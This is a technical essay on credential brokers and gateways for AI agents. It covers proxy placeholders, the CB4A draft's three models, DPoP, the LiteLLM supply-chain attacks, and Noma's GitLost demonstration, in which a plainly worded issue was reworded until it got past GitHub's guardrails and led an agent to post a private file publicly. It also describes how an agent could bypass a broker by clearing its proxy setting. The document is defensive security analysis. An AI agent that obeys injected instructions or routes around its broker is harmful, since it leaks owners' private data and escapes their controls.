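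A broker that only swaps placeholders would not have stopped the upload. It would have found no placeholder in the request and forwarded it with the attacker's key. A broker that rewrites the header would have replaced the attacker's key with the owner's, so the file would have ended up in the owner's account. The router behind inference.local also discards keys that the agent supplies, but this helps only if the agent cannot reach Anthropic's API by another route.

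Header rewriting is therefore safer against this attack, although Infisical describes the choice mainly as a matter of compatibility. Header rewriting does not help on services where a request made with the owner's own key can send data to a stranger, for example by posting a public comment on GitHub.

### Traffic that goes around the broker

HTTPS_PROXY is only a setting, which a program can ignore and an agent with a shell can clear. A request sent straight to GitHub still contains the placeholder, which GitHub will not accept, so the agent gains no authority. But direct requests also bypass the broker's rules and log, so the agent could send a private file to any server the network lets it reach.

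Infisical says Agent Vault "does not sandbox the agent" and advises customers to add a sandbox if the agent should not reach other local resources. To stop the agent from bypassing the broker, the owner needs egress control, which means network rules that set which outside addresses the agent can reach and by what route. Here, the rules would let the agent's machine connect only to the broker. CB4A, a draft standard for credential brokers, includes requirements to prevent bypasses.

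Sending all traffic through the broker does not by itself limit which hosts the agent can contact. By default, Agent Proxy forwards requests to hosts that no rule mentions, without adding a credential. Infisical chose this so that agents could read documentation and install software packages, but it also lets them contact an attacker's server.

Administrators can set Agent Proxy to block such requests. Agent Vault has a similar policy, "Access bundle hosts only", which allows exceptions for chosen hosts. Infisical's *Agent Vault* includes a sample log in which a request to the package site pypi.org passes and one to an invented site, evil-exfil.io, fails.

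OpenShell combines the proxy with the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox logs every outbound network call an agent makes* (2026) claims that OpenShell logs every connection, recording the host, the port, the program that made the connection and the decision. The proxy cannot replace placeholders in traffic that is not HTTP, or where the operator has turned interception off, because it does not read the contents.

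### Defaults in Tuskira's gateway

In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* described a free gateway of that name from the security company Tuskira. It works without placeholders when an agent uses MCP tools. The agent requests a tool by name and sends a gateway key and the name of a profile, which determines the tools the agent may use. The gateway checks both on every call, then fetches the real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the outgoing call. Because of this check, the gateway refuses a forbidden tool even if the agent has learned the tool's name from an injected instruction.

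The check restricts a caller only if the administrator has bound the key to a profile. Otherwise the caller can name any profile in a request header, so a thief who takes an unbound key from a test machine could choose the profile with the most powerful tools. A bound key gives the thief only what that machine's profile allows. Tuskira's sample profile for automated builds allows a single tool.

Infisical's built-in role for agents in Agent Proxy lets an agent use every brokered service in a project, across all environments and folders, unless the administrator writes a narrower role.

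Tuskira's gateway blocks private and loopback addresses by default. Its bundled configuration file also allows connections to the host machine and to loopback addresses, which programs use to reach services on the same machine. These exceptions are convenient for local testing, and Tuskira tells users to remove both on any shared installation.

The demonstration setup stores the body of each model request and response, up to 1 MiB each, so that the gateway's console can display them. These bodies can contain private code and anything else the agent put in a prompt. They could help an investigator find the injected text behind a bad call, which would not appear in the fields of Agent Vault's log. But someone who breaks into the gateway could also read them. Operators can turn the storage off with one setting.

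## Three ways to broker a credential: the CB4A draft

Infisical's and NVIDIA's proxies keep the real key and use it on the agent's behalf. A broker could instead issue the agent a weaker key or lend it the real one temporarily. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes all three options and specifies a system around them.

Kenneth Hartman of the SANS Institute published CB4A in March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document in the process that produces many internet standards. It is an individual draft with no status as a standard, so nobody is required to follow it, though the developers of at least one gateway use its categories to describe their product. The draft was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Hartman does not appear to have published a second version.

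### Proxy, short-lived token or loan

Model A covers proxies like Infisical's and NVIDIA's, which add the real credential to each request so that the agent never receives it.

In Model B, the broker uses the real credential to obtain a token that permits less and expires sooner. It gives this token to the agent, which then calls the service directly. One general method for obtaining the token is OAuth token exchange, in which a program presents one token to an authorization server and receives another. The large cloud providers also have their own methods.

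Model C is for services that issue only long-lived credentials. The broker hands over the real credential and schedules it to be revoked when the task ends or after a set period. Hartman advises against using this model for new integrations.

| | A: proxy | B: short-lived token | C: loan, then revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No real credential | A real, temporary credential | The real credential |
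| Added delay | An extra hop on every call | One exchange per token | None |
| Compatibility | Any service whose request format the proxy understands | Only services that issue short-lived tokens | Any service |
| Damage if stolen | Minimal | Limited by the token's scope and lifetime | Full, until revocation succeeds |

Hartman recommends Model B wherever the service supports it, mainly because a proxy that carries every call can become a bottleneck. He also lists the proxy as a single point of failure in Model A and says that Model B has none. That overstates Model B's advantage when tokens last 60 seconds, because agents could work for at most a minute after the broker stopped issuing them.

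### One Slack message under each model

Hartman's own example is an agent that posts a weekly summary to the #engineering channel in Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent first sends the broker a signed form, which Hartman calls a Task Request Envelope. Shortened, it reads:

```
"target": {
  "service": "slack",
  "action": "chat.postMessage",
  "resource": "#engineering",
  "scope": ["channels:write"]
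},
"justification": {"description": "Post weekly standup summary"},
"ttl_seconds": 60
```

The envelope also refers to a short-lived certificate that identifies the agent. The agent gets this certificate from SPIRE, an existing system that checks which program is running, and on which machine, before issuing one.

Under Model A, the broker gives the agent a session token that works only at the proxy and, in this example, expires after 60 seconds. The agent sends its message to the proxy, which adds the Slack token and forwards it. Because the proxy reads the whole request, it can refuse a message to any channel except #engineering. A thief who copied the session token would have to use it at the proxy before it expired, and could post only to #engineering.

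Under Model B, the broker would need a Slack token that lasts the 60 seconds the agent asked for and works in only one channel. Slack does not issue such tokens. According to Slack's *Using token rotation*, an access token never expires unless the app's developer turns rotation on, and then it always lasts 12 hours. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* gives the required scope as `chat:write`, not Hartman's `channels:write`, and the token does not restrict the channel, which is set in each request. The owner can partly limit the app by adding it only to #engineering, because a new app needs a further scope to post in every public channel. But the app could still send direct messages. For such services, Hartman falls back on the proxy, so his own example ends up under Model A.

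Under Model C, the agent gets the app's Slack token, and the broker revokes it after 60 seconds. If the app does not use token rotation, revoking the token usually cancels the installation's authorization too, so somebody would have to reinstall the app after every weekly summary. With rotation on, Slack cancels only that token, and the broker can obtain another. This works for a single agent, but Slack allows only two active tokens, so a third agent that needed one in the same minute would cut off the first. Until the revocation takes effect, anyone who stole the token could post wherever the app can.

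Model B works better elsewhere, although few services offer the lifetimes of "seconds to minutes" that Hartman has in mind. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, a temporary role session lasts at least 15 minutes. GitHub issues tokens to installed apps that expire after an hour. Both can be narrow, though. A GitHub token of this kind can cover a single repository and only the permissions the broker asks for, which would suit the issue-sorting agent. On AWS, the broker can attach a session policy to its request, and the agent's permissions are then whatever both the role and the session policy allow:

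effective permissions = role policy ∩ session policy.

If the role covers the folders finance/ and engineering/ but the session policy covers only engineering/, the agent can open only engineering/. Red Hat's *The last mile* describes a gateway that relies on this rule when it gives agents short-lived credentials for Amazon's file storage.

### The component that approves never holds a key

Hartman divides the broker into two components. The policy decision point reads the envelope and approves the request, denies it or refers it to a person. It has no access to credentials. The credential delivery point fetches the real credential from a vault, uses it to create the short-lived token and erases it from memory. It makes no policy decisions and acts only on a signed approval that states the exact scope and lifetime.

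Separating the decision point from the delivery point is meant to prevent an attacker who breaks into one from gaining the powers of the other. The decision point has to process text from agents that may be hijacked, so it is safer if it has nothing to steal. The delivery point is near the keys, so it should accept as little outside input as possible.

An attacker would gain more by controlling the delivery point than the decision point. An attacker who controlled the decision point and one agent could approve that agent's requests and receive temporary tokens from the delivery point, but not the credentials behind them. An attacker who controlled the delivery point could read each real credential while it was in use. They might also request credentials from the vault that nobody had asked for, unless the vault's own access rules prevented it. Hartman rates a compromise of the delivery point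 as a critical threat and accepts that Model B cannot remove it entirely.

He also says a home user can run every component on one computer with the same trust model. But Infisical's reason for putting the broker on a separate machine applies here too.

### Why the agent's reason does not count

The envelope contains a justification ("Post weekly standup summary" in the example), but the decision point must ignore it. The decision point bases its decision on the agent's identity, the service, action and scope requested, the agent's past behaviour, and the approval tier for that kind of request. The broker keeps the justification only for investigators.

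A hijacked agent can write any justification the attacker likes, and it loses nothing by lying. The agent also names the target, but lying about that doesn't help it, because the approval covers only the target it named. If it asks for #engineering, it gets at most #engineering, provided the service or the proxy can enforce that limit.

Under one of Hartman's own rules, a person asked to approve a request sees its justification along with the agent's identity, the action and the scope. An attacker can therefore use a false justification to persuade the approver, even if developers follow the specification. Hartman overlooks this when he concludes that following it leaves no risk from false justifications.

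There are three approval tiers:

| Tier | Kind of request | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk, authorized in advance and normal for this agent | Automatic, in under 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | Moderate risk, or unusual for this agent | A person answers a notification; no answer within five minutes, by default, means denial |
| 3 | High risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves after a login check with a security key or similar device; text-message codes do not qualify |

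In a company, Tier 2 and 3 requests go to the person who is responsible for the agent and knows its normal work. People who approve many harmless requests stop reading them, so Hartman adds rate limits, breaks after a run of approvals, and occasional harmless requests made to look suspicious to check that the approver is paying attention. He concedes that technical controls cannot fully solve this problem.

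The weekly summary would probably pass at Tier 1, but so would a message to the same channel containing a customer list or a malicious link, because the envelope does not include the message. The proxy in Model A could still inspect the text when it arrived, but the broker in Model B would never receive it.

### Tying a token to a key

A stolen short-lived token is still a bearer token until it expires. To make it useless to a thief, Hartman relies on a method that Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify for OAuth tokens. In CB4A it works as follows:

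1. The agent generates a private key and a matching public key, and sends the public key to the broker.
2. The broker ties the new token to that public key.
3. For every call, the agent signs a short proof with the private key and sends it with the token.
4. The service checks that the signature matches the token's public key and that the proof was made for this request. If either check fails, it refuses the call.

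If Slack supported DPoP, the main part of the proof for the weekly summary would look like this:

```
{
  "jti": "UNIQUE-ID",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://slack.com/api/chat.postMessage",
  "iat": 1775000000,
  "ath": "HASH-OF-TOKEN"
}
```

The fields contain a unique identifier, the HTTP method, the address, the time and a hash of the token. The service can stop a thief from resending a copied token and proof by rejecting identifiers it has already seen. The proof does not cover the request body, which in this example contains the channel and the message, so the proof would also be valid for a message to another channel.

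A thief with only the token cannot sign a new proof, but a hijacked agent can, because signing proofs is part of its normal work. Fett and colleagues discuss the same problem in web browsers, where a malicious script runs inside the program that holds the key. Even if a hardware module stores the key and never releases it, the script can request signatures while the program is online and send the signed proofs elsewhere. It can also obtain proofs dated in the future, unless the service requires a fresh random value in each one. Fett and colleagues think there is most likely no feasible defence at this level, and they leave the threat out of DPoP's scope. If an injected instruction makes an agent post to Slack, no proof has to be sent elsewhere, because the agent signs and sends the request itself.

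If the private key is in ordinary memory, an attacker who can read that memory can take both the key and the token, which Hartman lists as a remaining risk. His security section requires brokers to use DPoP, but his list of features for a minimum system includes Model B and leaves DPoP for the next level up. An owner who built only the minimum would give agents bearer tokens.

### No log, no credential

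The broker records each request, approval, issuance, use, expiry and revocation. An entry includes the agent's identity, a hash of the envelope, the scope and lifetime of the credential, and who approved it. The log is in a separate system, where neither half of the broker can change or delete existing entries.

If the log is unavailable, the broker must not issue credentials. Without this rule, an attacker could disable the log and then obtain tokens without leaving a record. The rule also means that a logging fault stops the agents' work. Hartman applies the same rule when the vault or either half of the broker fails. If only the approval service fails, Tier 1 requests continue and the broker denies the rest. In an emergency, two people together can bypass the decision point, for 30 minutes by default, but the log still records what happens.

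Under Model B, this rule cannot stop an agent from using a token that the broker has already issued, so an agent with an hour-long GitHub token could keep using it after the log failed. Even when the log works, the agent's calls go straight to the service, so the broker can record that it issued a token for posting but not what the agent posted. Hartman recommends comparing the service's own records with the broker's, which can reveal calls that match no issued token. Under Model A, the proxy can log each request as it passes through.

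### Keeping agents from going around the broker

Hartman's rules against bypass begin with the vault. The agent must have no network route to it, no permission to read its secrets and no access to the files where it stores them. The network should then force the agent's traffic through the broker. Hartman takes this from experience with cloud access security brokers, products that companies place between their staff and outside services. He suggests three ways to enforce it:

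- Firewall rules can block direct connections from agents to any service the broker handles.
- A small proxy beside each agent can check for a token from the broker before it forwards a request.
- The agent's address lookup can return the broker's proxy when the agent asks for the service.

Hartman's bypass rules fit Model A well but fit Model B, which he recommends, less well, because a Model B agent is supposed to connect to the service directly. The firewall rule would block the agent's legitimate calls, and the address lookup would send them to a proxy. Only the small proxies suit Model B, but they still put a proxy in the path of every call. They would spread the load better than one central proxy, but the owner would have to run one beside every agent. Hartman doesn't reconcile these rules with his recommendation of Model B.

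### Should the proxy come first?

*Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, by Christian Posta, argues that Hartman's recommendation is "backward" for most companies and that Model A should come first. Posta works on Solo.io's commercial version of agentgateway, an open-source gateway. He would accept Model B if every service tied tokens to keys and checked the proofs. But DPoP needs support from both the server that issues the token and the service that receives it, and he says that GitHub's personal tokens, ordinary API keys and most business services' OAuth tokens lack it. In practice, the agent therefore holds a reusable secret, even if a short-lived one.

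Posta has an interest in this conclusion. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes agentgateway as a project that routes agents' traffic to tools, models and other services, so it already follows Model A. But other companies have made the same choice. Infisical, which also sells a proxy, lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain among those that add credentials outside the agent's environment. Their adoption suggests that the design is practical, but doesn't show how well it scales.

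Hartman argues for B on the grounds of delay and throughput, but neither he nor Posta reports measurements of a proxy under load. A proxy's extra hop probably matters little to an agent that waits seconds for a model's output between calls. It would matter more to an agent that moves large files to and from cloud storage, and for that work AWS can issue suitably narrow tokens. A proxy also has to handle each service's request format. Posta counts the proxy's access to all the traffic as an advantage, despite the risk to private data.

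Hartman and Posta disagree less than they appear to. Hartman requires DPoP and, for services that do not support it, a proxy that checks the proof and then adds the real credential. If Posta is right that few services support DPoP, a company that strictly followed Hartman's rules would use Model A for most services today. Posta has the better argument for Slack and similar services. Model B is a reasonable choice when the service issues narrow tokens and the owner can tolerate a thief using one for 15 minutes or an hour.

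That balance could change if more services adopted DPoP. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), a later individual draft that also has no standards status, combines DPoP with token exchange for agents that use several providers. It would also depend on services supporting DPoP.

### The cost of Model A: a store of everyone's tokens

Token exchange can't produce tokens for services such as GitHub and Slack, because a company's login system can't create them. Each user has to approve access once in a browser, and agentgateway's commercial version then stores the resulting tokens by user and service. A newer method, ID-JAG, would let an administrator approve access instead, but Posta points out that the gateway would still have to store the tokens.

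The store is an attractive target, as the LiteLLM breach that Hartman cites illustrates. In the second part of his series, Posta asks how much of it an attacker could read after taking over the controller, the component that keeps and decrypts the tokens. Each token is encrypted with its own data key, and a master key encrypts the data keys. The answer depends on who can use the master key:

1. If the master key is in the same computer cluster as the controller, the attacker can copy it and decrypt every token later on his own machine.
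2. If the key never leaves Amazon's key management service, the controller has to ask the service to decrypt each data key. The attacker can still work through the whole store this way, but only while he controls the controller, and each request leaves a record.
3. If the controller has no standing permission to decrypt, it needs a new grant for each request from a separate broker. The broker has no copy of the encrypted tokens.

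In the third arrangement, the broker checks the user's login token and a single-use proof that the gateway signed within about the last 30 seconds. It then asks Amazon's key service for a grant that covers only that user and the target service. The key service rejects any attempt to use Alice's grant on Bob's token. The arrangement follows Hartman's principle that the approver should not hold credentials, and enforces it more firmly because the controller cannot decrypt anything by skipping approval.

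An attacker who controls the controller can still read the tokens it decrypts for live requests. One who also controls the broker can approve grants for any user, which again exposes the whole store. The third arrangement also adds delay and another component to protect. In October 2026, Posta added that Amazon's grants run into a scaling problem, and he proposes a variant to address it.

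## When gateway software is compromised: LiteLLM in March 2026

Posta asks what an attacker could read after taking over part of a gateway. An attacker can take over a gateway by tampering with its code before the owner installs it, which is called a supply-chain attack. In March 2026 a hacking group known as TeamPCP did this to LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway for language models.

### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

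LiteLLM accepts requests in OpenAI's format and translates them into the different formats used by more than 100 models, according to its documentation. It can also retry a failed request with another provider, which requires working keys for both. A company that uses eight providers will therefore usually give LiteLLM at least eight keys. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* calls the attack especially severe because a breach of the gateway can expose a company's access to all its providers at once.

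Developers can run LiteLLM as a proxy, a separate server that many programs share, or import it into a single program as a library. The library runs inside that program and can access any secrets there. TeamPCP's malware could steal from both kinds of installation.

### From a security scanner to PyPI

LiteLLM's developers published new versions through an automated pipeline that tested the code, scanned it for flaws and uploaded it. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) attributes the compromise to three weaknesses in this pipeline. All the steps shared one environment. That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to Docker registries and to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. The pipeline also ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning it to a specific version.

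*LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that TeamPCP compromised the Trivy scanner on 19 March. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, believe the altered scanner read the publishing credentials from environment variables. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They did not change the main source code on GitHub, so inspecting it there would not have revealed the attack.

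NetSPI instead reports that the attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account and used the pipeline itself. Neither version had a GitHub release, which fits LiteLLM's explanation better.

The scanner didn't need the publishing credentials, but it could read them because they were in the same environment, just as an agent with a shell can read a token stored beside it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends Trusted Publishers, which give a project's pipeline a short-lived token when it uploads a package. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the attack.

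### What the malware collected

The two versions ran their malware at different moments:

| | Version 1.82.7 | Version 1.82.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded on 24 March | 10:39 UTC | 10:52 UTC |
| Location of the malware | The proxy's server code | The same code, plus a startup file for Python |
| What triggered it | A program loading the proxy | Python starting in that environment for any purpose |

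A developer who used 1.82.7 only as a library was therefore safe, but 1.82.8 could steal from a machine even if its owner never used LiteLLM.

According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the malware collected environment variables, .env files, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to other machines. It encrypted the data so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. A victim who had recorded the traffic could not have used it to tell which secrets were stolen.

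If the malware found a credential for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines, it read the secrets of the whole cluster and tried to install a backdoor on every machine.

None of this depended on LiteLLM being a gateway. The same malware in any popular Python package would have stolen the same files, so the attack is not evidence that brokering fails. But on a proxy, the environment variables could include the key for every model provider the company used. Even after the malware had read the keys, egress control that let the proxy contact only its model providers would have blocked the upload to the attackers' address.

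### A frozen laptop

BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the researcher Adnan Khan saw two messages on the attackers' Telegram channel that morning. The messages announced a large supply-chain attack and hinted that the target had more than 35,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Another researcher, Rami McCarthy, identified the target as LiteLLM.

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, found the malware independently. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces his investigation. When his code editor, Cursor, started an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM, it installed version 1.82.8, which had been uploaded six minutes earlier. The malware started a new Python process, which ran the startup file again and so started another process. The laptop froze with about 11,000 processes running, and McMahon forced it to restart.

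This multiplication was a bug in the malware, and without it he might not have noticed anything. He investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at first told him that the suspicious commands were normal and probably came from a runaway Claude Code session. He kept asking, and the agent found the malicious file 27 minutes into the investigation. At 11:58 UTC he confirmed that PyPI was still distributing it and emailed PyPI's security team.

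### 40 minutes or two and a half hours?

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, ending with a quarantine at 11:25. But McMahon downloaded a fresh copy at 11:58, so the quarantine cannot have been fully in force by then.

The best figure for the total is two hours and 32 minutes, from PyPI, which imposed the quarantine. Counted from the upload at 10:39, that puts the start of the quarantine at about 13:11. PyPI also says the first report arrived one hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at 11:58, which is the same minute as McMahon's email.

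The number of downloads also depends on the length of the window. FutureSearch counted 46,996 in PyPI's public logs over its 46-minute window, which is the source of the 47,000 figure. That figure is much too low for the whole period, for which PyPI counted more than 119,000.

One automated system may download the same package many times, so the number of downloads is not necessarily the number of victims. Neither count separates shared gateways from laptops and test machines.

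Many users got the malicious versions because they had not pinned LiteLLM to an exact version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the latest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM allowed at least one of the malicious versions.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, estimated that the attack exposed close to 2,500 organisations. The two figures are close, but a company's domain in the archive does not show that the attackers got into its gateway, because the data could have come from one employee's laptop.

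### Who had to replace their keys

LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or run either version to treat every credential on the affected system as compromised, including API keys, cloud access keys, database passwords, SSH keys and Kubernetes tokens. Users also had to look for the backdoor, because an attacker who still had access to the machine could steal the replacement credentials.

The compromise did not affect customers who ran the proxy from LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs. The image used pinned versions and did not install LiteLLM from PyPI. LiteLLM's hosted service was also unaffected. Many of the installations most like a company-wide gateway were therefore safe, but a programmer who had never chosen to install LiteLLM could lose everything on a laptop.

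### Twenty agents and forty keys

Suppose a company runs 20 agents on separate machines and each needs two keys, all different. The company can leave the keys with the agents or put all 40 in one gateway and give the agents placeholders. The number of keys an attacker can steal then depends on where the malicious package runs:

| Where the malware runs | Keys lost if the agents hold them | Keys lost if the gateway holds them |
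|---|---|---|
| One agent's machine | 2 | 0 |
| All 20 agents' machines | 40 | 0 |
| The gateway | No gateway to attack | 40 |

If each agent's machine has a probability p of compromise in a year, and the gateway has a probability q, the company can expect to lose

20 × 2 × p = 40p keys without the gateway, and 40q keys with it.

The gateway has a lower expected loss whenever it is harder to compromise than a typical agent's machine. It is plausible that the gateway is harder to compromise, because it does not run commands that a model wrote after reading untrusted text. With invented values of 5% for p and 1% for q, using the gateway reduces the expected loss from 2 keys to 0.4.

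But the average doesn't show the risk of losing every key at once, which is higher with the gateway. Without the gateway, if compromises of the agents' machines are independent, the chance of losing at least one key in the year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the chance of losing all 40 is practically zero. With the gateway, the company has a 1% chance of losing all 40 keys and otherwise loses none. A company that could survive losing a few keys but not all 40 might reasonably prefer to spread them across the agents' machines.

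The LiteLLM attack weakens the case for spreading keys across machines, because the compromises were not independent. Twenty machines that installed the latest version on the same morning could all have had their keys stolen. The company would gain more by running several gateways with different keys and pinned software, or by issuing short-lived tokens and separating approval from issuance, as Hartman proposes.

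The calculation counts only stolen keys, not calls that an attacker on an agent's machine makes through the gateway.

### One place to patch, watch and revoke

Companies that sell gateways argue that concentration is an advantage. LiteLLM advertises "one control plane" that keeps credentials, spending and audit data tied to the right caller. An owner with one gateway has one program to patch, one stream of calls to watch and one list of keys to revoke.

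A gateway makes it easier to recover from a compromise. If malware reaches one of the 20 agents, the owner can cancel that agent's access to the gateway without replacing the 40 real keys. If malware reaches the gateway, someone has to replace all 40 keys through their providers, but the agents can keep their placeholders. Without a gateway, the owner would have to find every affected machine and install new keys on each.

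All of this depends on how the owner runs the gateway, and LiteLLM's own record in 2026 includes failures in patching, watching and revoking.

Owners need to patch quickly. In versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 of the proxy, a flaw in the code that checks API keys could let an attacker insert commands into a database query. These versions include 1.83.0, the first release after the March attack. But automatic upgrades are also risky, since they delivered the March malware. PyPI suggests waiting a few days, for example three, before installing a new version, except for urgent security fixes. This policy is easier to manage for one gateway than for 20 machines.

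Logging creates its own risk because a gateway's logs can end up containing keys. Six days before the TeamPCP attack, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy request headers, including plain-text API keys, into its spending logs and monitoring data. Anyone with access to those records could have read the keys.

In May, LiteLLM's staff accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the staff noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the company's systems. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the next malicious release, on 21 October, to that key and three stolen GitHub tokens.

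LiteLLM's first account of the October attack also described an internal gateway open to the public internet. The company believed the attacker had copied the engineers' GitHub tokens from that gateway's logs. It later warned that parts of its early updates were wrong, so this detail is less certain than the report of the unrevoked key. Keeping the gateway on a private network, as Infisical advises, would have made it harder to reach.

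By October LiteLLM had rebuilt its pipeline. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists Trusted Publishers, signed Docker images and a publishing account tied to one office laptop among the new safeguards, though the company had temporarily widened release rights the week of the October attack. FutureSearch had written in March that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the first attack, which is probably right because those attackers relied on a stolen publishing credential. In October the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second to approve the release and a third to delete the workflow records. The pipeline then built, signed and published the malware itself, so he did not need a stolen publishing credential.

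Users downloaded this version about 49,000 times, according to the cloud-security company Wiz. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials. Help Net Security reports that the new malware also targeted gateways specifically, trying to extract stored credentials and model settings from the databases of LiteLLM proxies.

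## GitHub Agentic Workflows and the GitLost leak

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM wanted the keys it held, but a gateway can leak private data even when it keeps every key safe. Noma Labs, Noma Security's research group, demonstrated this in July 2026 on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub had released as a technical preview that February.

With Agentic Workflows, a maintainer writes a Markdown file describing a task in ordinary language. GitHub's compiler turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow, and an agent built on Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini carries out the task. Sorting issues is a typical use.

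### Keys in separate containers

GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, explains the security design. It starts from the weakness that the Comment and Control attacks exploited, an agent that shares a machine with other programs' keys. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. It therefore runs the agent in its own container, without the model key or the GitHub token, and sends the agent's traffic through other components. Each one keeps a log:

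| Component | What it holds | What its log records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent container | No model key or GitHub token | Sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables |
| Firewall | A list of permitted domains | Network requests and their destinations |
| API proxy | The model provider's token | Metadata for model requests and replies, and authenticated requests |
| MCP gateway and its MCP servers | The GitHub token and other tools' credentials | Tool calls |

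For GitHub itself, this is Hartman's Model A. The agent requests a tool by name, and an MCP server behind the gateway makes the authenticated call.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture* documentation for the feature, maintainers should not rely on the API proxy to check which program in the agent's container is calling it. Any code running in the container can therefore send prompts at the owner's expense, as it can with OpenShell's inference.local.

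Coding agents also need access to compilers and other tools from inside the container. In its March article, GitHub described a read-only view of the runner's files, with empty folders laid over selected paths. The documentation describes a mode that lets the agent write to the runner's home directory and gives it some of the runner's environment variables. Programs often store keys in both places, so an earlier workflow step could leave a key where the agent can find it.

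GitHub also attaches files to the workflow run containing the prompt, the agent's proposed actions, any code changes, and the model's timing and token use. An investigator is more likely to find the text that led to a bad call from the prompt and the tool calls than from the fields in Agent Vault's log. A hijacked agent would also struggle to alter logs that other containers write. But neither of GitHub's two descriptions mentions a hash chain or a signature that would reveal later changes.

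### Writes that wait for approval

The agent can read from GitHub while it works, but it cannot write there directly. If the model's output calls for a comment or a label, a component called safe outputs stores the proposal until the agent exits. The proposal then has to pass several checks:

- The maintainer must have permitted this kind of write. The maintainer can also limit the number, for example to three pull requests per run.
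- Filters remove unwanted content, such as web addresses, and mask any text that exactly matches a stored secret.
- A second agent looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, with a different prompt. If it reports a threat, the workflow stops.

A separate job with write permission then carries out whatever remains.

This solves a problem that Agent Vault's path rules could not. If the owner of the sorting agent includes labels but not comments on the list of permitted actions, an injected instruction cannot make the agent post a comment.

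GitHub also cleans the text before the agent reads it. It disables mentions of other users, limits the length and turns HTML tags, including hidden comments, into ordinary text. The words remain, so a request in plain English still reaches the agent.

### How the private file got out

*GitLost* describes a workflow that ran whenever an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied in a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones. Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, used two of Noma's own repositories for the demonstration, a public one called poc and a private one called testlocal.

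The issue resembled a note from a sales executive after a customer meeting. It listed a few routine follow-up items, one of which asked in plain, visible text for the contents of a file in the private repository. GitHub's guardrails had blocked earlier versions, so Levi varied the wording until he succeeded with a version that presented the request as a continuation of the list. The agent then posted the file's contents publicly.

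MCP Directory's *GitLost* quotes the workflow file from Noma's public repository. The file requested only read permissions, allowed comments as the only kind of write, and named Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) names Copilot instead.

The permissions in that file covered only the repository it was in, so they could not have given access to testlocal. According to GitHub, a workflow that reads other private repositories needs additional authentication. This can be a personal access token stored as a secret. The maintainer can limit the token to selected repositories or choose "All repositories". Developers who commented on Noma's test issue said the researchers had created such a token themselves and given it access to private repositories.

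The configuration that MCP Directory quotes passed the token to the container running GitHub's MCP server, behind the gateway. The agent never held the token. The setting that MCP Directory cites puts the server in read-only mode, but it does not show whether the token itself was read-only, as MCP Directory says.

The attack consisted of these calls:

| Call | Could hiding the credential stop it? | Could the firewall? | Could the write checks? | Could the log? |
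|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the issue's text to the model | No, the proxy supplies the key | No, the agent needs its model | No, nothing is written to GitHub | No |
| The agent reads a file in poc | No, the MCP server supplies the token | No, the gateway is a permitted destination | No, this is a read | No, and the call is harmless |
| The agent reads a file in testlocal | No, for the same reason | No, it uses the same route | No, this is a read | Only if an alert stopped the run |
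| The agent sends the file's contents to the model and receives a draft reply | No | No | No, nothing is written to GitHub | Only if an alert stopped the run |
| The agent proposes the comment | No, a proposal needs no GitHub token | No, the proposal stays on the runner | Yes, but the maintainer had permitted comments | Only if something checked it before publication |
| A separate job posts the comment | No, this job has its own write permission | No, GitHub is the intended destination | Yes, if a check had recognized private content | Only if something checked it before publication |

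The read from testlocal was the harmful step, but the gateway handled it as an ordinary call because the token permitted it and the tool was on the list. Nothing in the request showed that a stranger had asked for the file.

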